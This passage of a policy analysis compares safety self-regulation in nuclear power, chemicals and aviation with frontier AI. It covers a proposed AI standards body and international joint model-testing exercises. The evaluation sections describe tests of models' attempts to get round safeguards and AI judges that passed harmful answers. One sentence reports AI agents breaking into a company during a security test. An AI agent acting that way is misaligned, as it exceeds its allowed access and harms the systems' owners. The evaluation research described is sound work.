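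| Bach and Newman | Regulators' own choice | Rules on insider trading and their enforcement | Third and fourth |

The three lotteries provide good evidence that meetings can change what organisations do. But the practices that spread mostly benefited whoever adopted them. Better management came with higher sales, and the average Nanchang firm's profit rose by about twice what the meetings cost to organise and attend. Reminder letters bring in tax revenue, and Hjort and colleagues chose them partly because they were cheap, easy to introduce and not obviously controversial. They warn that changing beliefs may not lead as readily to policies that are more expensive or politically sensitive. VAT registration is the most likely exception, because it can bring a tax bill, but the law was changing at the time.

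A mayor benefits from sending reminder letters regardless of what neighbouring mayors do, so the decision is easier than the developers' choices in the two games. The mayor only had to learn at the meeting about a benefit they had missed. A developer considering whether to delay a launch until outside testers have finished already knows what it would lose by waiting, and a presentation won't remove that loss.

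The Nanchang managers and Brazilian mayors also had more power than most people who attend AI workshops. The managers generally owned their firms and could change them immediately, and the mayors had wide control over local policy. The Brazilian tax officials' beliefs became more accurate too, so the information passed from mayors to their staff, whereas an incident responder returning from a workshop has to pass it up to their superiors.

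Passing on news of the grant is the outcome in the lotteries that comes closest to a costly safety practice, because a manager who told a competitor about it might lose business. Managers did so about half as often in the more competitive groups. A tip about a grant is a small sacrifice compared with a delayed launch, so the same reduction can't be assumed for costly safety norms. But the result is experimental evidence for the sceptics' claim that competitors hold back what could hurt them, and against the stronger claim that they share nothing.

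The evidence on cause was weaker in studies where the stakes were higher. A government that stops jailing its opponents may risk losing power, so the outcome Greenhill studied could reach the fifth level. But nobody assigned governments to organisations at random. Research on industry programmes that ask members to spend money on safety, such as the chemical industry's Responsible Care, has the same problem.

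None of these studies concerns a meeting about AI. A lottery would be more practical among a wider group than among the leading developers, who are too few for random assignment to reliably produce comparable groups. If the 280 or more founding members of NIST's AI Consortium applied for a series of workshops on incidents, NIST could admit half of them by lottery at once and the rest two years later. Those still waiting would be the comparison group.

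Even that number is small. If a third of the organisations would have adopted a practice without the workshops, and all those admitted attended, adoption rates in the two halves would have to differ by about 11 percentage points for an investigator to confidently rule out chance. The organisers would also need to ask the second half where they got any new procedures, in case they copied them from the first.

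The most informative outcome would be how the organisations acted when reporting an incident was expensive. Real incidents just before a launch may be too rare to compare, so the organisers could add an unannounced exercise in which each company's executives had two days to decide whether to notify an authority about a staged intrusion and hold back a product. If the organisations admitted first chose to notify clearly more often than those still waiting, and their real reports later showed the same difference, prior willingness could not explain the result, because only the draw would have separated the two halves. If the two halves behaved alike, and those still waiting had not copied the others, the sceptics would be right that such workshops mostly attract the willing.

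## Do shared safety practices need penalties behind them?

Competitors in nuclear power, chemicals and aviation have met for decades to agree on safety practices, starting after accidents in each industry that alarmed the public. A nuclear operator that ignores the agreed practices can lose its insurance, while for years chemical companies faced no penalty for ignoring theirs. Three industries that differ in many other ways are too few to isolate the effect of penalties, but their records give some idea of what meetings achieve with and without penalties.

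### Nuclear power: ratings in front of other chief executives

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Little radiation escaped, but every American company with a reactor had reason to fear that voters and politicians would turn against the whole industry. By the end of the year the companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every operator joined. Joseph Rees called his study of it *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), because an accident at one badly run plant could close the others, however well they were run.

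INPO writes standards for running a plant, including training and maintenance. Roughly every two years it sends a team of fifteen to twenty people to each plant for about two weeks. Some are on loan from other operators, so a maintenance manager from another company may watch a repair. The team presents its findings to the company's chief executive, who has to explain how the company will fix each problem. The next team checks whether it did.

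Each plant also gets a rating from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year the chief executives meet in private and hear one another's ratings. An executive whose plant has a bad rating must sit among peers who know that it endangers their own plants. Johnston would call this social influence. These executives can order changes when they get home, unlike the engineers at an AI workshop.

INPO cannot fine a company or close a plant. But the operators insure their plants through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires them to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can order a plant to shut down.

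Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests how much INPO depends on the regulator. INPO had criticised the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, for years, but embarrassment among peers did little to change the company while the plant was still earning money. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then blamed the company's senior managers in a scathing report, and soon afterwards the president resigned and the chairman retired early.

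American reactors have run much better since INPO began. By the industry's own count, the average reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times a year around 1980 and about once a year in the early 1990s. According to the US Energy Information Administration, the plants produced 56 per cent of their maximum output in 1980, 66 per cent in 1990 and 88 per cent in 2000.

It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare with, and the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979. From the late 1990s, companies also sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to firms that sold power on the open market and so lost money whenever a reactor stood idle. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) linked deregulation and the mergers that accompanied it to a 10 per cent improvement in operating performance.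 The sales came too late to explain the earlier fall in unexpected shutdowns, so that fall is better evidence for INPO's effect than the later rise in output.

A reactor can run with few shutdowns and still be unsafe. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining to hold the pressure. INPO's teams and the NRC had both missed the damage, and the NRC had let the owner run the plant for several weeks past the agency's first proposed inspection date.

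INPO keeps its reports and ratings confidential so that operators will be frank. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold INPO reports from a public-interest group. The secrecy probably encourages frankness, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a poor rating predicts trouble.

### Chemicals: codes without inspectors

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Four years later the American chemical industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that Canadian companies had started, and made it a condition of membership. Members accepted codes covering areas such as pollution prevention and plant safety. Their executives met in regional groups to discuss progress, much as nuclear executives did. But each company graded itself, and no outsider inspected it. When Andrew King and Michael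 Lenox studied the programme, the association had not expelled any company for ignoring the codes.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They used data on about 3,600 plants from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which plants must report their releases of toxic chemicals. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release, and tracked how far each plant was above or below that estimate.

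Pollution fell across the industry, but King and Lenox found no sign that the programme made members improve faster, and members improved more slowly than non-members. Companies with worse records for their type of plant were also more likely to join, perhaps because they had the most to gain from the programme's reputation.

That selection effect makes the comparison less reliable. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for it using data on 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms between 1988 and 2001. They used the characteristics of a firm's other plants, which influenced how likely the firm was to join but should not have affected pollution at the plant in question. By their estimate, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution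 in the whole sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the difference amounts to more than three years of average progress.

The correction works only if a firm's other plants have no separate influence on the plant being measured. That assumption would be false if a company moved dirty production from one site to another. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but neither of two studies using different methods found the benefit the programme's supporters expected.

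The programme appears to have done better at preventing accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, also from 2013, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of roughly two-thirds. This result depends on a similar assumption, but it has a plausible explanation. An explosion wrecks the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, whereas the neighbours bear much of the harm from pollution. Shared codes may work without penalties when a company mainly needs to learn how to protect itself. The two payoff tables for AI developers differ in a similar way, since agreement was enough to settle test settings but not release dates.

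After years of criticism, the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, changed the programme in the 2000s. Members now need outside auditors to certify their management systems, and they publicly report results such as emissions. Certification makes it harder for a company to claim a procedure that its staff don't use. However, the auditors certify that a company has a system for setting goals and correcting failures, and a company with such a system can still pollute heavily. A company can also leave the association and go on selling chemicals. The data in all three studies end before certification began, so they can't show whether certification helped.

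### Aviation: remedies with names and deadlines

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) brings together American airlines, aircraft makers, pilots' unions and government agencies. It began in the late 1990s, after two crashes in 1996 killed 340 people and a White House commission called for cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 per cent within ten years.

A CAST team of specialists studies the records of one type of crash, lists what went wrong at each point and proposes remedies. It scores each remedy by how likely it would have been to prevent those crashes. A second team considers cost and feasibility. CAST then adopts the most promising remedies and gives each a lead organisation and a timetable. A third team tracks their introduction and re-estimates the remaining risk.

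Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quarter of all fatal risk comes from pilots flying a sound aircraft into the ground. Specialists judge that a warning device would have prevented 80 per cent of those crashes, and half the fleet has it. The device removes 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 10 per cent, of the total risk. Fitting it to the other half would remove another 10 per cent, and CAST can compare that gain with what the same money would achieve elsewhere. AI developers could not yet do this calculation for most of their safeguards, because they have few serious accidents on record and no agreed way of describing them.

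The risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008, according to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA credits CAST for this along with new aircraft, regulations and other activities. Nobody knows what the airlines would have done without the meetings. Fatal crashes are also so rare that one more or one fewer can noticeably change the rate.

CAST promoted devices that warn pilots when they are approaching the ground, but in 2000 the FAA also ordered airlines to install them by 2005. CAST's meetings may have improved the rule and made airlines more willing to accept it. An airline that ignored CAST would still have had to buy the devices, so their success doesn't show that voluntary agreement is enough.

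Good records don't guarantee action either. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found more than 15,000 cases of aircraft and helicopters passing close to each other near that airport in the preceding three years or so. No one had used the existing data to close the helicopter route.

### What frontier AI has

| | Nuclear power | Chemicals before certification | US airlines | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
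|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inspection** | INPO's teams and the NRC | None under the programme | FAA inspectors | Voluntary tests of models, with company auditors due |
| **Exclusion** | Loss of insurance | Loss of membership | Loss of the right to fly | None |
| **Shared fate after one firm's accident** | Strong | Moderate | Strong | Weak so far |
| **Regulator able to step in** | Can close a plant | Can enforce pollution law, but not the codes | Can ground an airline | Can fine in the EU, but has no settled federal powers in the US |

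Voluntary tests of models reveal little about whether a company follows its own safety procedures, but audits might reveal more. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported in December 2026 that the companies behind the White House accord had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of that month and had promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. But each company will hire its own auditor, whereas an INPO team answers to an organisation that all the operators own.

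AI development is also harder to inspect. Inspectors can physically examine aircraft and nuclear plants, but developers train their models inside data centres that outsiders can barely see into (SiliconANGLE, 2026). To find out whether a developer had skipped a safety test, an auditor would need access to its computer records and staff.

AI developers have less reason than nuclear operators to fear one another's accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. By September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all supported slower development, so some leaders evidently saw a shared danger. But investors did not pull out of the industry. In October, the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls for the industry to* (2026) described founders and investors in San Francisco welcoming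 the government's hands-off approach. A nuclear operator would be unlikely to welcome light regulation just after a competitor's serious accident.

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models. The American government's powers are less settled. An article in Lawfare describes two government restrictions that officials later lifted through informal negotiations, and says neither side seems to think such improvisation works. A developer can't easily predict what would make the American government act, so the threat of action does little to support any particular safety practice.

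### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Some developers want an industry body to fill part of this gap. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation to test the most powerful models before release. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, explains that he modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Brokerage firms pay for FINRA, which oversees them under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

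FINRA and its predecessors have relied on people from the industry to write rules, inspect firms and discipline offenders, while the SEC reviews the rules and keeps control of the most important decisions, according to the Cato Institute (2026). Another Cato Institute article points out that most brokers can't do business outside FINRA, so expulsion can force a firm out of the industry. Members therefore have to take a rule seriously even when they voted against it. According to Lawfare, FINRA's rules have the force of law, and the features that matter are compulsory membership, industry funding and a supervising agency that can direct or veto.

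Lawfare mentions the electricity grid as another industry with this arrangement. Reliability standards for American and Canadian power companies were still voluntary in August 2003, when a blackout cut power to about 50 million people. The official inquiry found that companies had violated the standards, and its first recommendation was to make them compulsory. Congress did so in 2005 and provided for fines.

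The AI proposal has so far moved in the opposite direction. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that in July the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator to vet models with industry's help. A draft executive order then failed to win enough support within the administration. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of the American reporting, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed new controls. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

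OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been meeting in a working group since July, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). OpenAI publicly confirmed the joint work on 15 September, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch a standards body by the end of the year or early in 2027. It was tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

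SAFA was therefore a plan when these reports appeared. Most of the detail comes from unnamed people familiar with it, and no charter from the founders confirms their account. The three companies are the only confirmed participants. 李 reports that the working group had discussed possible leaders, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but had not yet approached some of the people on its list.

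According to 李, SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents and certify auditors. It would also specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary promises. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members doubted that CAISI had enough resources to do this, but nobody had settled how the two would divide the work.

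Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the founders had also not said what SAFA could do to a company that broke its rules. Without compulsory membership or a supervising agency, SAFA would lack the features that make FINRA's threats credible. It would resemble Responsible Care after certification more than FINRA, because outside auditors would examine members but a company could leave and keep selling. The Frontier Model Forum has the same weakness. According to a second Lawfare article, the Forum could become the basis of a supervised self-regulator if Congress gave it legal authority and made membership compulsory.

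A body without legal powers could still rely on others to impose some penalties. Insurers could charge more to cover a developer that failed a SAFA audit, and government departments or large companies could refuse to buy its models. INPO gets much of its influence this way. But nuclear operators already had a mutual insurer, and the September reports contain no sign that AI developers plan to create one.

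Critics disagree about whether SAFA would be too weak or too strong. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that self-policing was "no substitute for hard law". Steele (2026) draws a similar lesson from finance in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*. He thinks self-regulators there can do a narrow job but can't replace public oversight. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum suggested to The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new organisations mainly to respond to public worry, which is close to what Meyer and Rowan meant by ceremony.

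Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, had the opposite fear. Two days before OpenAI confirmed the plan, he accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. His complaint has some merit, because SAFA would decide which models count as frontier models and so need testing. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, were not expected to face assessment in the first round. If customers later demanded SAFA's approval, those companies would have to meet standards their competitors had written. A government supervisor could reduce this risk by striking out rules that protect the founders, as the SEC can with FINRA's.

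The founders partly agree with the critics who want safety practices to have legal force. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), less than a week before it confirmed the joint project. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also welcomed a federal framework, but said that the leading companies had to create a standards body even without government support.

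Other agreements bring in different companies without adding penalties. Meta and Nvidia signed the White House accord, whose members also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, according to Business Standard's *Industry experts call for India-specific AI safety rules, not US model* (2026). Cohere and nine other companies signed a declaration from Paris in November, in which they accept some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that Google and Meta had not signed it and that no one had explained how to enforce it. A developer that disliked SAFA's rules could therefore point to its membership of a less demanding group.

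SAFA could provide better evidence on penalties than the older industries do if it starts without them and gains them later. Suppose that after two years the US government refuses to buy models from any developer that released one despite a failed SAFA test. An investigator would need SAFA's confidential record of models that failed shortly before launch to check whether each developer delayed the release to fix the problem. Robinson says only weeks separate one generation of models from the next, so even a few companies would soon provide a useful number of cases. If members usually waited during the first two years, even though waiting cost them sales, shared standards would have been enough. If they usually released on time, and only the developers with large government contracts began to wait once the buying rule took effect, the practice would have needed the penalty.

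## Have governments and developers come to test AI models in the same way?

If a government refused to buy models that had failed a safety test, it would need to know that another competent team would have reached the same result. Otherwise a developer could blame the testers' settings, sometimes correctly. The Network has worked on this problem since November 2024. Its members ran three joint testing exercises and issued their first written guidance in July 2026. They now agree on much of what a good evaluation involves. It is less clear that they would give the same model the same score, because after the first exercise they mostly divided the testing between them instead of repeating one another's work.

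### Three teams test one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that anyone can download. Their specialists met every week, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published the results for its first meeting, in San Francisco. The teams chose well-known public tests on which good models already scored well, because they wanted to study the testing rather than the model.

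One test, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Even so, the model got 96.4 per cent of the problems right in the American test, 94.8 per cent in the British one and 89.9 per cent in Singapore's. The teams then exchanged code and read one another's transcripts. They traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and in how much the model could write before being cut off. After they fixed the code, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2 per cent, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from 6.5 points to 1.6.

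They could not remove the gap this way on a second test, SQuAD2.0. It asks questions about a passage, including some that the passage does not answer, to see whether the model makes something up. The British team measured a score of 73.3 out of 100, Singapore's team 77.5 and the American team 82.7. The Americans had asked the model for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the others had given basic ones. The gap came from how much effort each team had put into getting a good performance out of the model, not from a mistake, and the right amount of effort depends on the purpose of the test. The teams found it more informative to report the range of scores from different approaches than to pick one.

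### How one model gets two scores

A model's score can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets at each task. Suppose a test has 100 hacking tasks. The model always solves 20 of them, never solves another 40, and has a 20 per cent chance of solving each of the remaining 40 per attempt. With one attempt at each task, it solves 28 on average (20 plus a fifth of 40). If it gets ten attempts and needs only one success, its chance of solving each uncertain task rises to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent, and its average score doubles to about 56. Evaluators call the score from ten attempts "pass@10".

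Two teams could both report that they allowed ten attempts per task and still get different scores. A team that averages all ten would report 28. A team that counts a task as solved only if most attempts succeed would report about 20, because the model would almost never succeed in most of its attempts at the uncertain tasks.

Extra attempts help only if the model tries different things. This depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. At a temperature of zero, the model nearly always takes its most likely next step, so ten attempts may be ten copies of one attempt. If that approach happens to solve 8 of the uncertain tasks, the model scores about 28 however often it tries. Evaluators can also improve the instructions or supply better tools, which they call capability elicitation. Suppose this doubles the chance of success on each uncertain task to 40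 per cent:

| Settings (invented) | One attempt | Any success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature zero, basic instructions | 28 | 28 |
| Higher temperature, basic instructions | 28 | 56 |
| Higher temperature, better instructions | 36 | 60 |

Real models give inconsistent results on many tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the Network's third exercise, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others at 45 of the 79 tasks in a hacking test called Intercode, and another did so at 39. An official worried about criminals who can keep trying should look at pass@10, while a company choosing a reliable assistant should look at the average.

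### Dividing the work

The second and third exercises were larger, and the institutes took on different jobs:

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leaders** | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore and Japan for languages, United Kingdom for hacking | Singapore for fraud and leaks of private data, United Kingdom for hacking |
| **Models** | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Unnamed models working as agents |
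| **Languages** | 14, in one of the three tests | 10 | 9 |
| **Tasks** | Mathematics, reading, multilingual questions | Harmful requests, attempts to get round safeguards, hacking | Fraud, handling of private data, hacking |
| **Main comparison** | One team's scores with another's | An AI judge with human reviewers | Two AI judges with human reviewers, and one test setting with another |

The first exercise suggested the subject of the second. The American team had tested Llama in fourteen languages and found that it did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, but the team had written its examples of reasoning in English. In February 2025 the institutes pooled their native speakers and prepared more than 6,000 translated prompts. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages using its own software. A separate AI model assessed whether each answer was acceptable, and the institutes'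 staff checked the results in the languages they knew.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the automated judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. In six of the ten languages, they disagreed on more than 5 per cent. Most often, the model had begun with a warning and then given harmful help, and the judge had accepted the warning. In one case, a user gave a named man's address and asked about running a DNA test on a lock of his hair. The model explained what the test would need and advised consulting a lawyer. The judge passed the answer as factual and cautious, but the human reviewer failed it because it seemed to encourage the test.

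A uniform test could also mislead because laws differ between countries. One prompt tested whether a model would help a user infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. Canada's reviewers pointed out that the copyright had expired there in 2016. If every country had used this prompt, the scores would have looked comparable but measured different things.

For the hacking tests, the members agreed on prompts in advance and used Inspect, the British institute's free software for running evaluations. Inspect sends tasks to the model, gives it tools, handles errors and records what happens. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reported that this made reviewing the results faster than in November. The institutes had apparently learned from their trouble with GSM8K to settle such details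 before testing.

The third exercise, in July 2025, took place without the United States. In the part on fraud and private data, the agents behaved safely in about 46 per cent of cases for one model and 23 per cent for the other. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* recorded that the two AI judges disagreed with the human reviewers more often than the single judge had in February, by about 23 and 28 per cent on average. For instance, when a task told an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, the judges classed the task as harmless. The models and tasks had changed since February, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, but they give little support for letting an AI judge assess agents on its own.

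In the hacking part, Australia, the UK and the EU's AI Office first ran the same basic tests and then each varied different settings. Raising the limit on how much text a model could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words) produced almost no extra successes. Two sets of more elaborate instructions lowered one model's success rate on Intercode from 67.5 per cent to about 62 per cent. Higher temperatures, which make output more random, also worsened one model's results but hardly affected the other's. The affected model is Model E in the full report but Model F in UK AISI's summary.

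Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, used the published reports to record what each institute had done. The institutes that led an exercise also ran models and built the tools for analysing the results. The reports contain no sign that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any of the three exercises. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third, but Singapore ran them and scored them by its own method. Money alone cannot explain this division of work, because Canada is rich. Adan and colleagues add that a report may omit some of what an institute did, and that an institute may have chosen its limited role.

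The division of work was efficient, and it let native speakers catch errors that no single institute would have found. But when one institute runs all the tests, nobody learns whether the others would have got the same scores. Staff who only translate and review answers also get less practice in choosing test settings, which were the source of the differences in November 2024. The two AI judges used in July 2025 were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's reviewers were well placed to notice the errors in Kiswahili but had no control over the judges.

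### From San Diego to Seoul

In December 2025 the US institute, CAISI, hosted the Network's members in San Diego, alongside a large AI research conference, and companies and other technical organisations joined them. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement from these discussions, which the Network published on 13 February 2026. The Network agreed that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they begin, fit the settings to the purpose of the test, and consider different languages and cultures. They should check the quality of their results, report how uncertain those results are, and report each evaluation separately. They should also explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work and write the main findings so that a non-specialist can understand them.

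Few evaluators would object to any of this, and a team could accept every point and still choose one attempt or ten. The harder matters went onto a list of five open questions:

- whether an evaluation needs a theory of how the ability it measures could cause harm
- what to do first when money and time are short
- which information to withhold
- how flexible a standard report form should be
- how to test a whole AI system, including the software around the model

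By the Network's meeting in Seoul in July, individual institutes had written papers on three of these questions. France's institute advised evaluators to identify which decision a test would inform, start with light tests, and go further only if those found something. Singapore's institute discussed testing whole systems, and Canada's discussed what to withhold. Each paper gives one institute's view, so the questions remain open for the Network as a whole.

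*Best Practice*, the guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is more specific than the February list. It covers automated evaluations, in which software or an AI judge grades the answers. It recommends that evaluators record the temperature, the number of attempts, how they combined the results, which company's servers ran the model and whether its safeguards were on, and that they keep full logs. They should always score answers in the same way, but may adapt the instructions to each model to find out the most it can do. This distinction addresses the disagreement over SQuAD2.0, because two teams may now use different instructions for a good reason, but should explain why.

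The Network also recommends dividing the tasks into three sets. Evaluators try out ideas on two to five tasks, refine their instructions and settings on 70 to 80 per cent of them, and use the remaining 20 to 30 per cent only for the final score. This prevents a team from tailoring its instructions to the questions it will report on, but it leaves few tasks for the final score on small tests. Cybench, a hacking test that the Network used in two exercises, has 40 tasks, so only 8 to 12 would remain, each worth 8 to 12 points. Two teams that followed the advice could get quite different scores by luck. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the number of tasks in a set matters more.

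### Whose practice prevailed

The Network built its guidance on an American draft, NIST AI 800-2. CAISI published the draft on 30 January 2026, after San Diego but two weeks before the Network's points of agreement, and took comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes its contents. The two texts compare as follows:

| | NIST AI 800-2, draft of January 2026 | The Network's guidance, July 2026 |
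|---|---|---|
| **Intended readers** | Technical staff of developers, users of AI and outside evaluators | Outside evaluators, especially new ones |
| **Scope** | Automated tests of models and agents | Automated tests of models, with readers referred elsewhere for agents |
| **Choosing what to measure** | First of three parts | First of two main parts, with the American text recommended for more detail |
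| **Running the test** | Second part | Second main part, with design principles guided by the American text |
| **Analysing and reporting results** | Third part | No such part, and interpretation excluded |
| **Drawing out a model's ability** | Called "performance optimisation" | Called "capability elicitation", with added detail |

The guidance's overall plan is American. The Network says it meant to add more specific advice for outside evaluators, especially on elicitation, and much of that advice is British. For instance, the three sets of tasks come from UK AISI's protocol. Singapore contributed advice on fitting tests to a budget and on graders whose verdicts vary. The guidance lists Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot as examples of suitable software. The American, British and Singaporean institutes had also led the first joint exercise. None of the 27 works in the bibliography was published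 by the Australian, Canadian, French, Japanese, Kenyan or South Korean institutes.

The bibliography also omits the reports on the Network's three exercises, though the guidance includes some of their lessons, such as running several trials and checking AI judges' ratings against people's. The Network's most distinctive work had been on languages and agents, but the guidance gives no specific advice on testing in several languages, although the February list did. It also leaves most of the special problems of agents to other publications. After Seoul, the members planned to work on agents next, according to UK AISI.

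Raustiala's prediction that networks export the rules of their strongest member fits the plan of the guidance fairly well. CAISI encouraged that reading when it said in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the preliminary consensus "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts" and promised to keep advocating for American interests. But an agency has good reason to tell its own government that foreigners followed its lead. CAISI also finished its draft after hosting the San Diego meeting, so it may have picked up ideas from the other members. The most detailed part of the guidance relied on British advice, so the guidance was not purely American. The meetings seem to have combined the methods of the three best-prepared institutes and made them available to the other seven.

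### Signs of use, and other reasons to agree

An evaluator's methods could match the guidance without the Network having influenced them. The British and American institutes would follow most of it even if the Network had never met, because they wrote much of the underlying material. The same is true of METR, a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models, since the Network refers readers to METR's own protocol for agents. There would be better evidence of influence if a small private evaluator began to separate its tuning tasks from its final tasks after July 2026 and cited the guidance as the reason, or if an institute that had previously only translated and reviewed answers ran its own tests by the new method. The Network's members had not yet shown publicly that they could apply the guidance together. As of October 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no joint exercise after the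 one in July 2025.

The Network's influence on developers is harder to establish, because it wrote for outside evaluators. Developers usually publish their own test results when they release a model. If these reports began to state how many attempts a model had and how the developer combined them, the developer might have taken the idea from NIST AI 800-2, which addresses developers directly, or might have been responding to European law. The Network notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires evaluations to be reproducible and to give results that hold outside the test. This gives developers a reason to record their settings whether or not their staff went to Seoul.

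Developers can also learn methods by having their models tested. In November 2024 the American and British institutes published results from "separate but complementary tests" of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024). NIST says that its draft reflects what CAISI learned from evaluating models with leading American AI organisations, so CAISI and developers probably influenced each other. If a developer's engineers now test models much as CAISI does, they may have learned the method while preparing a model for CAISI's staff to test.

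Shared software can produce agreement with even less discussion. Two teams that use Inspect with its standard settings will make many of the same choices without thinking about them. Their scores will be closer, but they may also share the software's faults. If all three teams in 2024 had used software that misread the same answers, their GSM8K scores would have matched and nobody would have looked for the error.

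The specialists also form a small community that extends beyond the institutes. Magda Dubois, who worked on the third exercise, is an author of five of the 27 works in the Network's bibliography, and some of her co-authors belong to other organisations. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists the researchers Australia drew on for the second exercise, who came from a university, a public research agency, a non-profit institute and private companies. In March 2026, researchers at Princeton sent findings on the reliability of agents to NIST in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The specialists resemble Haas's epistemic community, whose members agree on what counts as proof. The specialists exchange ideas through papers and shared code, and those who change employers take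 their habits with them. The Network's meetings are one of several places where they meet.

The Network's own contribution is clearest where these other channels were weakest. A British-American agreement would not have brought in Kiswahili, Farsi or Telugu speakers to check an AI judge, and using Inspect would not have revealed that a copyright had expired in Canada. The British and American institutes might well have agreed on attempts, temperature and instructions without the other eight members, since they had their own manuals and worked together directly.

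### A test before and after guidance

In the November 2024 exercise, three teams' scores on one test moved closer together after the teams discussed their work, which sets a small precedent for measuring the effect of guidance. But the teams could see one another's scores while they looked for errors, and they fixed a fault in their code rather than applying agreed guidance. A fair test would have the teams work separately until all of them had submitted their scores.

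Suppose twelve teams took part, including private evaluators and developers' own testers who had not helped write the guidance. Each team would use its usual methods and software to estimate the most that one model could do on a set of hacking tasks. The organisers would then choose six teams at random to study the guidance and discuss it at a workshop, while the other six continued their usual work. All twelve would then test the same model again on new tasks of similar difficulty, still using their original software.

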